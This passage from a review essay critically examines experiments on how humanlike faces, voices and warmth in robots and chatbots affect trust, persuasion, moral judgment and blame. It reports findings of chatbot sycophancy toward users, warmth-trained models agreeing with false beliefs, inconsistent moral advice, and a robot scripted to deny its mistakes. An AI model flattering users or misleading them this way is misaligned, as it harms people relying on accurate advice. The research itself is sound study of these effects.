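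Their explanation for the effect is also hard to assess. They argue that people trusted Iris more because they attributed a humanlike mind to it, and their statistical analysis fits this. But they measured this by asking people how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A good self-driving car needs all these abilities, so people who gave high ratings may simply have thought the car was good at driving.

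*Almost Human*, a 2016 paper by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, came closer to testing over-trust. In its three experiments, participants got on-screen advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain. This is among the best evidence for critics of humanlike design, because continuing to trust an adviser after its advice becomes unreliable is over-trust. But the differences in trust largely disappeared when all the advisers responded to their errors in a humanlike way, so how an adviser responds to a mistake may matter more than how it looks.

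Apologies can also restore some trust in a machine that looks nothing like a person. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials and counted bricks. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered most, and ratings of its competence only partly, so people seem to have forgiven the robot without fully regaining confidence in its abilities. The study did not include a comparison with a robot that failed and said nothing, so some of the recovery might have happened without the apology.

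In 2020 Manisha Natarajan and Matthew Gombolay tested several robots as advisers in a timed game. The robot's behaviour and how humanlike people thought it was were the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. This is consistent with human likeness encouraging deference, but, as in the surveys of chatbot users, people may have seen a robot as more humanlike because they already trusted it.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports the experiment that best separates the effect of a machine's appearance from the effect of the information it gives. Appearance had no effect. The experiment tested the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which holds that people trust a machine when they can predict its errors. According to this model, a humanlike face might raise people's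 ratings of the machine at first, but it won't help them tell good advice from bad unless it indicates when the machine is likely to be wrong.

Carter and colleagues analysed data from 93 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM. SAM identified half of the 96 ships correctly. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Half of the students were shown SAM as a realistic humanoid robot, which other people had picked from ten images as the most competent and trustworthy. The other half were shown a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

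SAM also spoke in one of three ways. In one version, its voice was flat. In another, its pitch rose and fell at random, which sounded more human but meant nothing. In the third, its pitch rose on the wrong part of the advice, as if in a question, and fell when the advice was right.

Average trust ratings were 4.93 with both the robot face and the lens, so the rise that Carter and colleagues had thought possible did not appear. The face also did not affect students' ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice. The evidence for these null results is moderate, since the data were about four times as likely if appearance had no effect on ratings as if it had one.

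The voice mattered only when its pitch carried information. Carter and colleagues measured how well students separated right from wrong advice with a statistic called d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. Someone who accepted 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice would score about 2. Students averaged 2.06 with the flat voice, 2.16 with the random one, and 4.54 with the informative one, which is close to perfect.

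This result is encouraging for designers who want to use humanlike cues honestly, but it would be hard to reproduce in a real system. SAM's voice rose every time the advice was wrong, and a system that could detect all its errors could correct them instead of signalling them. Students had also practised telling the two tones apart. The experiment had no version in which SAM displayed the word "unsure", so it can't show that a voice conveys doubt better than text does. HATEM predicts that either a voice cue or text would help.

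The null result for the face also calls for caution, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more humanlike than students who saw the lens did. Carter and colleagues then showed both images to 17 other people, who rated the robot as far more humanlike. People may hardly notice the difference when they see only one image and are busy identifying ships. That is a weakness in the experiment, but users of real systems also usually see only one version while busy with a task. Both versions of SAM had a man's name and voice, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of those cues.

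Carter and colleagues list earlier experiments with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone and an industrial robot in which humanlike features also did not change how people used the machine. They cite others in which such features lowered trust, including one with an industrial robot whose face people found distracting.

Carter's students were much better at rejecting bad advice than Holbrook's drone operators, and this probably has little to do with how the machines looked. The researchers had told the students that SAM struggled in fog, and the students found out after every ship whether they had been right. The drone operators had no warning signs to look for and no feedback. How much people defer to a machine seems to depend far more on whether they can check its advice than on whether it has a face. This fits de Visser's finding that human likeness mattered more under uncertainty.

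Experiments with newer humanoid robots have added little so far. For *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) built a small humanoid that used the language model GPT-4o and gestured to match the mood of its answers. Six people solved a crossword with help from the robot and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT running on the same model. On average, they found the voice-only version more helpful (4.33 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted the two equally. Six people are too few to support any conclusion, and the robot also had a worse voice. Participants seem to have valued the voice-only version's smoother conversation more than the robot's physical body.

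A more human face may not even make a robot look more trustworthy. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people altered pictures of a small robot and found that a cartoon face seemed more trustworthy than a human one. However, these were only first impressions of pictures, and nobody had to rely on the robot.

### Moral and risky choices

Robots can also influence people's answers when neither has better information than the other. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. In their 2018 paper, *Children conform, adults resist*, adults gave way to a group of people but not to a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine did give way to the robots, getting 87% of answers right on their own and 75% with the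 robots present. About three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

Adults conformed to other people on this task but not to robots, which counts against the theory that people automatically treat machines as social actors. The result is still compatible with the drone study, because the adults could see which line was longer and didn't need the robots' answers, whereas the drone operators were unsure of what they had seen. The children could see the lines too, which suggests that they were responding to social pressure. A robot's social presence in itself therefore seems most likely to be a problem for children. But all the robots were humanoids of the same kind, so we can't tell from this experiment whether three box-shaped devices that talked would have had less influence.

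In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues had 180 students play a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned a little more money, but if the balloon burst, they lost what it had earned. Some students played alone, some with a silent robot beside them and some with a robot that urged them to keep pumping. Those with the encouraging robot took more risks, while those with the silent robot took no more than students who played alone.

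The students who took more risks also earned more money. People tend to play this game too cautiously, so the robot's encouragement was, on average, good advice. The experiment shows that a robot can get people to take more risks, but not that they will follow its advice when doing so loses them money. A robot that encouraged people to gamble when the odds were bad would be a better test of over-trust. Again, the experiment used only one kind of robot and didn't compare it with a recorded voice or written message giving the same encouragement.

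Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams showed in 2019 that a robot may weaken a moral norm without giving any advice. Some robots ask for clarification of an ambiguous order before considering whether they should obey it. If someone told such a robot to smash a colleague's computer, it might ask which computer they meant, which implies that it is willing to do it. After seeing a robot respond to immoral orders this way, people judged the forbidden action to be more acceptable in that situation.

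This influence is subtler than a robot pointing to an exit, and people may find it harder to resist because nobody asks them to agree to anything. Jackson and Williams argue that robots that use language are especially able to affect human morality, partly because people see them as moral agents. If so, a more humanlike robot might weaken norms more. Their experiment did not test this, because it varied what the robot said and not how human it looked. A chatbot without a body could also ask the same question.

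## Experiments with chatbots, voices and avatars

Researchers can change a chatbot's name, voice or face without building anything, and they can test each version online with hundreds or thousands of people. This makes it easier to change one cue at a time than it is with robots. But chatbots that run on language models word their answers differently in each conversation, so if people trust a friendly version more, the reason may be its friendliness or better answers. Researchers can keep the answers the same by writing them in advance, though people then no longer have a real conversation. Hardly any of these experiments gave people wrong advice, so most can show a rise in trust but not over-trust.

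### A text chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two unusually large studies, with 3,500 people in total. Three of the four authors work at Google, which sells chatbots, but they tested GPT-4o, which is made by Google's rival OpenAI.

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a machine, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human traits. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious by choosing one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

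The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. People mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

The three-quarters figure may overstate how many users think chatbots have an inner life. A rating scale suggests the idea of consciousness to people who may not have been thinking about it, and some may have taken "conscious" to mean alert or attentive. But the open answers don't show that people reject the idea, because someone can believe that a machine is conscious without giving this as the reason it seemed human. The counts from those answers are also rough, because a language model did the counting and even the human coders often disagreed about which themes an answer contained.

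For the second study, the researchers gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the chatbot, varying its design and sociability separately. The humanlike design had a human emoji, a local first name (Alex in English), casual language and replies that varied in speed and length. The machinelike design had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

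People who used a chatbot with both the humanlike design and the sociable manner rated it 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people whose chatbot had neither. The effect was fairly small (d ≈ 0.3), probably because every version ran on a model that already produces humanlike conversation. People did not rate the more humanlike version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

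The researchers used a trust game to measure trust through behaviour. Each participant started with 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to give the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot chose how much to give back. For example, if someone gave 60 points, they kept 40 and the chatbot received 180. The person finished with 130 points if the chatbot returned half, or 40 if it returned nothing.

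People gave almost exactly as much to the least humanlike version as to the most humanlike one (d = 0.002). An ordinary significance test can't show that two groups are the same, because a small or noisy study can also fail to find a difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, with d = 0.20 as the smallest difference they would care about. The data ruled out a difference that large or larger in either direction.

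With about 600 people per chatbot version, the 90% confidence interval for the effect on trust runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.10. The average effect of about 0.3 that Xu and colleagues found for robots and the 0.36 that Klein found for text chatbots are both far outside this range. A larger difference between the chatbots might still have affected trust, since these cues changed perceived human likeness by only about a third of a standard deviation.

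The game measured trust in the chatbot's generosity, because the researchers told participants that it aimed to maximise its own points. Someone who wouldn't risk giving it money might still believe what it says about medicine. The questionnaire results are somewhat reassuring, because they covered whether the chatbot's information was correct, and the humanlike versions did not significantly raise reported trust in the whole sample. But the chatbot mostly made small talk and gave no set advice, right or wrong, so the study can't show whether anyone relied on it too much.

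Human likeness did affect how much people wrote. Users of the most humanlike version sent more messages (d = 0.25), although the chart of this result labels the measure as message length. Some of the increase may come from the chatbot's follow-up questions, which prompt replies. In the first study, 76% of people said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to add humanlike cues even if the cues don't increase trust.

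The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike cues raised reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the feeling that it would make a good friend. In Japan, the humanlike design without the sociable manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risks of humanlike design depend on culture.

That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Only about 100 people per country used each version, which is enough to detect an effect of d = 0.40 reliably but not a smaller one. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. About five would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The researchers call these results exploratory. Japanese users did not find the most humanlike version significantly more human than the plain one, so they may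 have disliked something else about the humanlike design, such as its casual tone. The Japanese result also conflicts with the meta-analysis *Bridging the trust gap*, which found a stronger link between anthropomorphism and trust in Eastern cultures.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested only text. They warn that a voice or a body might have stronger effects, and that people who want medical or financial advice might respond differently from people chatting about food.

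### Adding a voice

A voice can make the same information seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans a system's answers to 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, and some people also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The listeners rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. However, they did not rate the system as significantly more trustworthy overall, and they were not clearly more or less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere.

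Because the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the higher ratings. The voice's human likeness might explain them, but so might repetition, since listeners both read and heard each answer, and familiar information often seems truer. The study also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether a voice makes people worse at spotting errors.

These results illustrate why humanlike cues should be distinguished from anthropomorphism. People who saw the system as more humanlike also rated it as much more trustworthy. The voice made people see the system as more humanlike, but it didn't make the system seem more trustworthy overall.

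Cohn and colleagues also had the system call itself either "I" or "the system". The choice made no difference to how humanlike it seemed. People rated answers about medication as more accurate, and answers about careers as less accurate, when the system used "I". The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving a personal opinion on careers.

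Spoken conversations can change people's opinions, though not necessarily because of the voice. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to take one side or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

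| GPT-4o's position | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | Conversations in which it offered new evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None given | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

The control group heard no arguments, and nobody had the conversation in writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of what GPT-4o said. Differences between the three versions of GPT-4o suggest that the arguments mattered a lot. All three spoke aloud, yet people's views moved more than twice as far when GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough as when it argued the opposite. It also argued the first position better, and often changed the subject when arguing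 the second. Because the question is a matter of opinion, nobody could count wrong answers. Good arguments for one side may also be harder to find, or people may have been reluctant to admit that they had moved towards an unpopular view.

To isolate the effect of voice, researchers would need to have the same chatbot make the same case aloud to some people and in writing to others. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. GPT-5 changed people's opinions more in both typed conversations (32 people) and spoken ones (24 people) than in control conversations about unrelated subjects. But the main tests compare each format with the control conversations, not speech with writing, and with so few people, a direct comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference. People in the spoken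 conversations also saw a transcript, and the propositions, such as whether social media make people stupid, were again matters of opinion. A four-week trial did compare voice with text, but it measured loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, not whether people took its advice.

A voice's accent may also affect trust. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2018 investment game in which people entrusted more money to a system with a standard southern English accent than to systems with regional accents, but only when the system gave them good returns. The accent seems to have added to trust that the system had earned, which is less worrying than if it had kept people investing after bad returns.

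### Adding a face

Chatbots with a face usually have a voice as well, and experiments often test the two together. In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) had 80 people in the UK fill in a questionnaire about their personality or everyday memory lapses. Half typed their answers to follow-up questions from a chatbot, and half spoke to a photorealistic avatar they had chosen from six. Both interviewers ran on the same language model.

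People's answers to the avatar were about twice as long (an average of 29 words against 14) but slightly less clear. They were no more satisfied, and on average they did not disclose significantly more things about themselves. The face may not have made the answers longer, since people tend to say more than they type. Of the 40 people who talked to the avatar, 18 would have preferred to type and 13 would have stayed with the voice. Some found it creepy, and one said the conversation felt fairly natural as long as they avoided looking at the screen. The avatar mainly asked questions. At the end, people could ask it to help interpret their results, but only seven of the 40 did, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone relied on its explanations.

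*Less Artificial, More Intelligent* describes experiments in which realistic digital humans handled simple customer service tasks. When the digital humans had communication problems, as current ones do, people felt more affinity for them than for chatbots but otherwise responded to both in much the same way. This matches the pooled studies, in which human likeness affected liking more consistently than it affected trust.

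Comparing a face and voice with a voice alone would reveal more about the effect of the face itself. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, but with only ten people, all psychology practitioners pretending to be distressed first-year students. Each talked to two AI supporters, once with an animated human on the screen and once by voice alone. Average trust was 7.05 out of 10 with the animated human and 7.5 without it. The gap was wider for how well the conversation addressed their concerns (7.2 with the animated human and 8.15 without it).

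In interviews, some of the practitioners said a friendly face made it easier to talk. Others found the expressions distracting, and one liked being able to imagine someone they trusted. The study's averages could easily be due to chance. The two formats also ran on different companies' systems, so both the voices and the faces may have differed, and the AI composed new replies each time. Wen and colleagues noticed no invented facts in the replies and did not test bad advice.

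Canales, Roble and Neff, in *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*, controlled the script much more carefully. They asked 66 people to imagine that a lump in their kidney might be cancer and that they needed a second opinion. Each person interviewed three doctors in virtual reality: one realistic, one drawn as a caricature and one in between. The doctors described their skills and principles in recorded speeches that other people had rated about equally convincing.

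Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three styles. When people had to choose a doctor, they picked the in-between style more often than chance (p = 0.044). This loosely fits Mori's advice to aim for a moderate likeness, but the statistical evidence is weak, and some participants did not notice that the styles differed. The doctor's identity affected the choice much more than the style did. Only 15% of participants chose one particular doctor, whichever style he appeared in. When asked to explain their choice, 44 of the 66 participants mentioned qualifications or competence, and only three mentioned features of the avatar.

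This study is a useful test of appearance, but it provides less evidence about trust in AI because the researchers told participants that the avatars represented human doctors on a new virtual-reality telehealth system. A cartoonish avatar doesn't make a real doctor less qualified, but participants might judge a cartoonish AI differently. The doctors also gave no medical advice, so the study couldn't test how appearance affects trust in incorrect advice.

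Canales and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which avatars did give advice. Researchers compared a person on video with an animated version. People found the animated version eerier, but only the content of the advice changed their opinions. If that holds generally, people don't distrust an adviser just because they find it eerie, contrary to a common inference, at least when the advice is sensible. An eerie face may then lose a company some goodwill without protecting anyone from bad advice.

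### A famous face

Trust in a famous person seems to carry over to a digital replica. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with customer service avatars that performed identically, though some looked like a celebrity. People rated the celebrity replicas as more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and they reacted less badly when a replica made a mistake.

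*Celebrity at Your Service*, a 2023 conference paper by the same team, describes an experiment with a digital copy of the actor Hugh Jackman. Customers again forgave the celebrity avatar's mistakes more readily than an unknown avatar's. An error damaged the avatar's trustworthiness just as much whether a human or an AI controlled it.

Of the experiments on faces, these come closest to showing over-trust. Customers cannot tell from Jackman's face how often the software behind it is wrong, so a mistake should count against his replica as much as against any other avatar. But the researchers measured impressions, engagement and willingness to use the service, and customers who forgive a mistake would not necessarily act on one. The comparison avatars also had human faces, so the difference comes from fame rather than human likeness. A text chatbot that used Jackman's name might have had some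 of the same advantage.

Alan Dennis, a co-author of the study, has suggested that public health organisations could use such replicas. According to the University of Warwick's *remaking public service*, his team compared a digital Jackman with an unknown digital human in a skin cancer campaign, and both the celebrity and the chance to interact increased trust and enjoyment. Jackman has had skin cancer, which may have made his replica more credible on this subject than on others, although the software has no such experience. Extra trust helps when the message is sound, as it presumably was here, but these results don't suggest that a famous face would help a sound message more than a false one.

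### Warmth and appearance

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's humanlike design and sociable manner separately. The design alone raised perceived human likeness by 0.204 points, and the manner alone raised it by 0.181. The design included casual language as well as a name and an emoji, so it wasn't purely a matter of appearance. Neither the design nor the manner changed how much money people entrusted to the chatbot.

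In medical consultations, bedside manner seems to matter more than a realistic appearance. In an experiment that Canales and colleagues cite, Zhengyan Dai and Karl MacDorman (2018) had 738 people play the patient of a doctor with either a good or a poor bedside manner. Some saw a human actor on video and others saw a computer-animated double. People were more willing to follow the doctor's advice when his bedside manner was good, and slightly more willing to follow the animated double than the actor. The experiment concerned a human doctor, whose warmth may indicate how carefully he treats patients, whereas a chatbot's warmth may only reflect its instructions. Dai and MacDorman did not compare good advice with bad, so their experiment doesn't show whether a pleasant manner would also lead people to follow a harmful recommendation.

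Chatbots are often both warm and agreeable, but this combination can reduce trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang ran an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted its answers to the user's opinions. Agreement raised trust in the unfriendly chatbot by making it seem more genuine, but lowered trust in the friendly one, which then seemed insincere.

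Frantzi and colleagues looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing a person's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. They found it in 87% to 98% of the spoken conversations, depending on GPT-4o's instructions. People who had a sycophantic conversation felt more understood and found GPT-4o more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more than other people's. If this is right, people are poor judges of when a chatbot has influenced them, and companies will learn little by asking users whether they felt pressured.

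The evidence for that conclusion is weak, however. Few conversations were free of sycophancy, so the researchers had little to compare the others with. Their estimate of sycophancy's effect on opinions is close to zero (−0.05), but the standard error of 0.25 means the data are consistent with an effect of about half a point in either direction. That is larger than the shift produced by the version that argued feminism had gone too far. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random.

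Keeping the advice constant is the right way to isolate the effect of warmth, but it can hide a risk in real products. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to sound warmer and then tested their accuracy. The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals, including in medical answers, and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The study did not test how people responded to the models. Still, if a company makes a chatbot warmer and this also makes it less accurate, users who trust it as much as they reasonably did before may now trust it too much.

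### Moral advice from a chatbot

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT influenced people's moral judgments without a face or voice (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

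They then gave 767 Americans one of two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging the case, each person read one of ChatGPT's arguments, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

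People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it, even when they knew the argument came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without reading it. When the researchers asked what that answer would have been, people still tended to choose the side the argument had supported.

We can't tell whether this advice is right without settling the dilemma. But an adviser that recommends opposite actions in the same case is unreliable whichever answer is correct, and people who follow it are trusting it too much. Each participant saw only one argument, so like Holbrook's drone operators, they had no way to know the adviser was unreliable.

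Krügel and his co-authors later tested whether people follow such advice because of the reasons it gives. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons. This was also true when the advice supposedly came from a moral adviser. They suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a difficult choice.

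That seems to conflict with the conversations about feminism, where the better-argued side moved people further. One possible explanation is that most people already had a settled view of feminism, and it may take an argument to shift one. In the control group, opinions before and after the recording were almost identical (r = 0.94). Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so a recommendation without an argument may be enough to sway them.

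These experiments show that people can defer to a machine on a moral question. Krügel and his co-authors changed the name attached to the advice and whether it came with reasons. They didn't give ChatGPT a warmer manner, a voice or a face, so their results can't show whether these humanlike features would have made people more likely to follow its advice.

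## Experiments on blame and responsibility for a machine's decisions

Krügel and his co-authors had a chatbot advise people on a moral dilemma. In other experiments, a machine makes the choice itself, and people judge the machine. These experiments are relevant to over-attribution because someone who blames a robot for a death may be assigning it responsibility that belongs to the people who built and deployed it.

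### One dilemma with different agents

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the trolley dilemma set in a coal mine. A runaway train is heading for a wall, where the crash will kill the four miners on board. A robot can flip a switch to divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a single miner instead. Flipping the switch is the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives, while leaving it alone fits a deontological rule against killing.

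In the standard experiment, researchers keep the story the same and change who decides whether to throw the switch. Some participants read about a human, some about a humanoid robot and some about a mechanical-looking one. Each participant usually reads about one agent making one choice, then rates how wrong the choice was or how much blame the agent deserves.

The most useful comparison is how much each agent's choice affects the blame it receives. If people blame both a human and a humanoid robot more for flipping the switch than for leaving it alone, but don't do so with a mechanical robot, they seem to be judging the humanoid by the norms they apply to people.

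### What people expect of any robot

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first such comparison between humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed robots more for failing to do so. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found similar judgments in the United States and Japan.

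People don't always want robots to save the most lives. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that rescued two people who were to blame for it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. It also describes research in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not the same decision by a machine.

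These experiments compare a human with a robot, so their findings are mainly about machines in general. The differences may come from people's beliefs about robots, such as that they calculate well or lack compassion, regardless of how the robots look.

In a 2016 paper, Malle and his colleagues tested the effect of appearance by showing people drawings of different robots. According to Laakasuo's summary, people judged the mechanical robot differently from the human in two of the three studies, blaming it more for inaction than for sacrificing someone. Their blame for the humanoid robot followed much the same pattern as their blame for the human.

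This is the most direct evidence that a human shape leads people to judge a robot by human norms. It also suggests that the shape can reduce blame, since people may excuse a humanoid that does nothing while four miners die, as they might excuse a person. But the effect did not appear in all three studies, and it may depend on the particular drawings.

### The moral uncanny valley

Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, proposed that people judge a robot's choices more harshly when it looks almost human. They used pictures of four agents: a man, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, and "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. In earlier tests, people had found Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. Participants read three or four dilemmas in which one of these agents either sacrificed someone to save others or refused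 to, and rated each decision from 1 (very immoral) to 7 (very moral).

The first study tested 150 people in a Finnish library, and the second tested 398 people online. Decisions by Sonny and iClooney scored about 0.7 points lower than the same decisions by the man and Asimo in the first study, and about 0.4 points lower in the second. The decision itself had a larger effect, with refusals scoring 1.1 points higher than sacrifices in the online study.

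This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because the studies compare only two pictures with two others. Testing more people can't show how they would judge other robots. Asimo is also a humanoid, so the studies don't simply compare humanlike robots with mechanical ones.

Some participants may have recognised Sonny from the film. Laakasuo and colleagues doubt this mattered, because iClooney got similar ratings, but they had made iClooney from Sonny's face. They also point out that iClooney was creepier than Sonny but did not score significantly lower. People may therefore have reacted less to creepiness than to an agent they couldn't classify as human or robot.

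For his 2023 follow-up, Laakasuo recruited 624 people online and used full-body photographs of four real robots and a human. Participants first rated how creepy and moral the agent seemed and how much of a mind it had. They then judged its decisions in dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge.

The uncanny valley effect reappeared only when the robots sacrificed someone. In those cases, the decisions of the two creepiest robots scored about a third of a point lower than those of the human and a less creepy robot. When the creepiest robots refused to sacrifice anyone, their decisions scored about a third of a point higher. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and appearance made no significant difference overall. The original finding, that people rate near-human robots lower whatever they decide, did not replicate. The new results suggest instead that people are especially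 reluctant to see a creepy robot take a life, even to save others.

Only one of the two creepy robots, a lifelike android, looked nearly human. The other, which contributed most to the effect, looked very mechanical. The study therefore provides some evidence that appearance matters, but not that near-human appearance does. When Laakasuo adjusted for how creepy each robot seemed, the valley for sacrifices shrank and was no longer significant. Adjusting for how much mind people saw in the robots made little difference. This seems to conflict with Gray and Wegner's view that near-human machines are unsettling because they seem able to feel. However, Laakasuo averaged agency and experience (the ability to feel) into one score, so his test could have missed an effect of experience alone.

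Laakasuo suggests that people judge a decision partly by what they expected of the robot. Participants had initially rated the human as the most moral agent and the android as the least. Compared with these ratings, the human's decisions to sacrifice someone disappointed people most, while the android's were about as moral as they had expected. When the agents refused to sacrifice anyone, both creepy robots exceeded expectations by more than the others did.

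This pattern arises partly because a low initial rating can fall less and rise more than a high one, even if people judge every agent's decisions in the same way. The analysis was also exploratory. Expectations may well matter, but a better test would change them, for instance by telling some participants that a robot had behaved well in the past.

In a second study, Laakasuo showed computer-generated faces to 221 library visitors and found no valley. He concludes that the effect requires photorealistic pictures. But the test may have been too insensitive to detect it. The data are barely compatible with a difference as large as the one in the 2021 online study. The visitors also did not judge sacrifices and refusals significantly differently, although this difference was large in both online studies.

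Malle's humanoid drawings led people to judge a robot more like a human, whereas people rated the decision of Laakasuo's android to sacrifice someone as less moral than a human's. At least three differences between the studies could explain this. Malle's team measured blame for the agent, used a dilemma with a switch and showed drawings. Laakasuo measured the morality of the decision, used dilemmas in which the agent is more directly involved in the killing, and showed photographs. Until researchers vary these one at a time, designers can't use either result to predict how people will judge a particular robot.

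### Blaming a robot in the room

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012) reports an experiment in which 40 students had a real dispute with a humanoid robot called Robovie. In a vignette study, by contrast, participants lose nothing and the robot can't answer their complaints. According to *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), Robovie first made conversation, gave a short lesson about bonsai trees, paid a compliment and told a dry joke. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that 92% of the students engaged with it in ways that went beyond social convention.

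Robovie then judged a scavenger hunt. Time reports that the students had two minutes to find seven items to win $20, and that Robovie told them they had failed, no matter how well they did. When they objected, it said it never made mistakes like that. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. The students held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

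The students' arguments with Robovie usefully supplement ratings of imaginary robots. But the 65% figure includes anyone who thought the robot was even slightly to blame, and the script invited blame by having Robovie tell the students it was responsible for its ruling. Hidden people were operating the robot, so the students were blaming it for something people had arranged.

Every participant met the same humanoid robot, Robovie, and the researchers asked about a vending machine and a human only in an interview. So the study can't show that Robovie's humanlike body attracted more blame than a talking box would have.

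Lee and colleagues' results suggest that meeting a robot does not always lead people to blame it. They had Nao, the small humanoid, tell the mine story as its own experience and admit that it had not used the switch. In one version, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants who watched on video rated the robot's blame at an average of 3.13 out of 7 in the United States and 2.59 in the Netherlands. The emotional robot seemed more capable of feeling, and also of thinking and planning, but neither perception reliably predicted blame.

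Lee and colleagues had a robot tell the story to 106 people in the laboratory and concluded that the participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. However, their main analysis tested whether people who saw more mind in the robot blamed it more. They didn't, but this alone does not show that blame was low.

The robots' presence may matter less than what people have at stake. Students in the Robovie experiment had just lost $20, while participants in the Nao experiment heard about an obviously fictional mining accident.

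### Ordinary accidents

Runaway-train scenarios are also a poor model of how robots hurt people. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) note that most actual injuries involving robots have happened in industry, where reports attribute them to unsafe practices, human error or mechanical faults. It is often unclear whether a robot's choice played any part.

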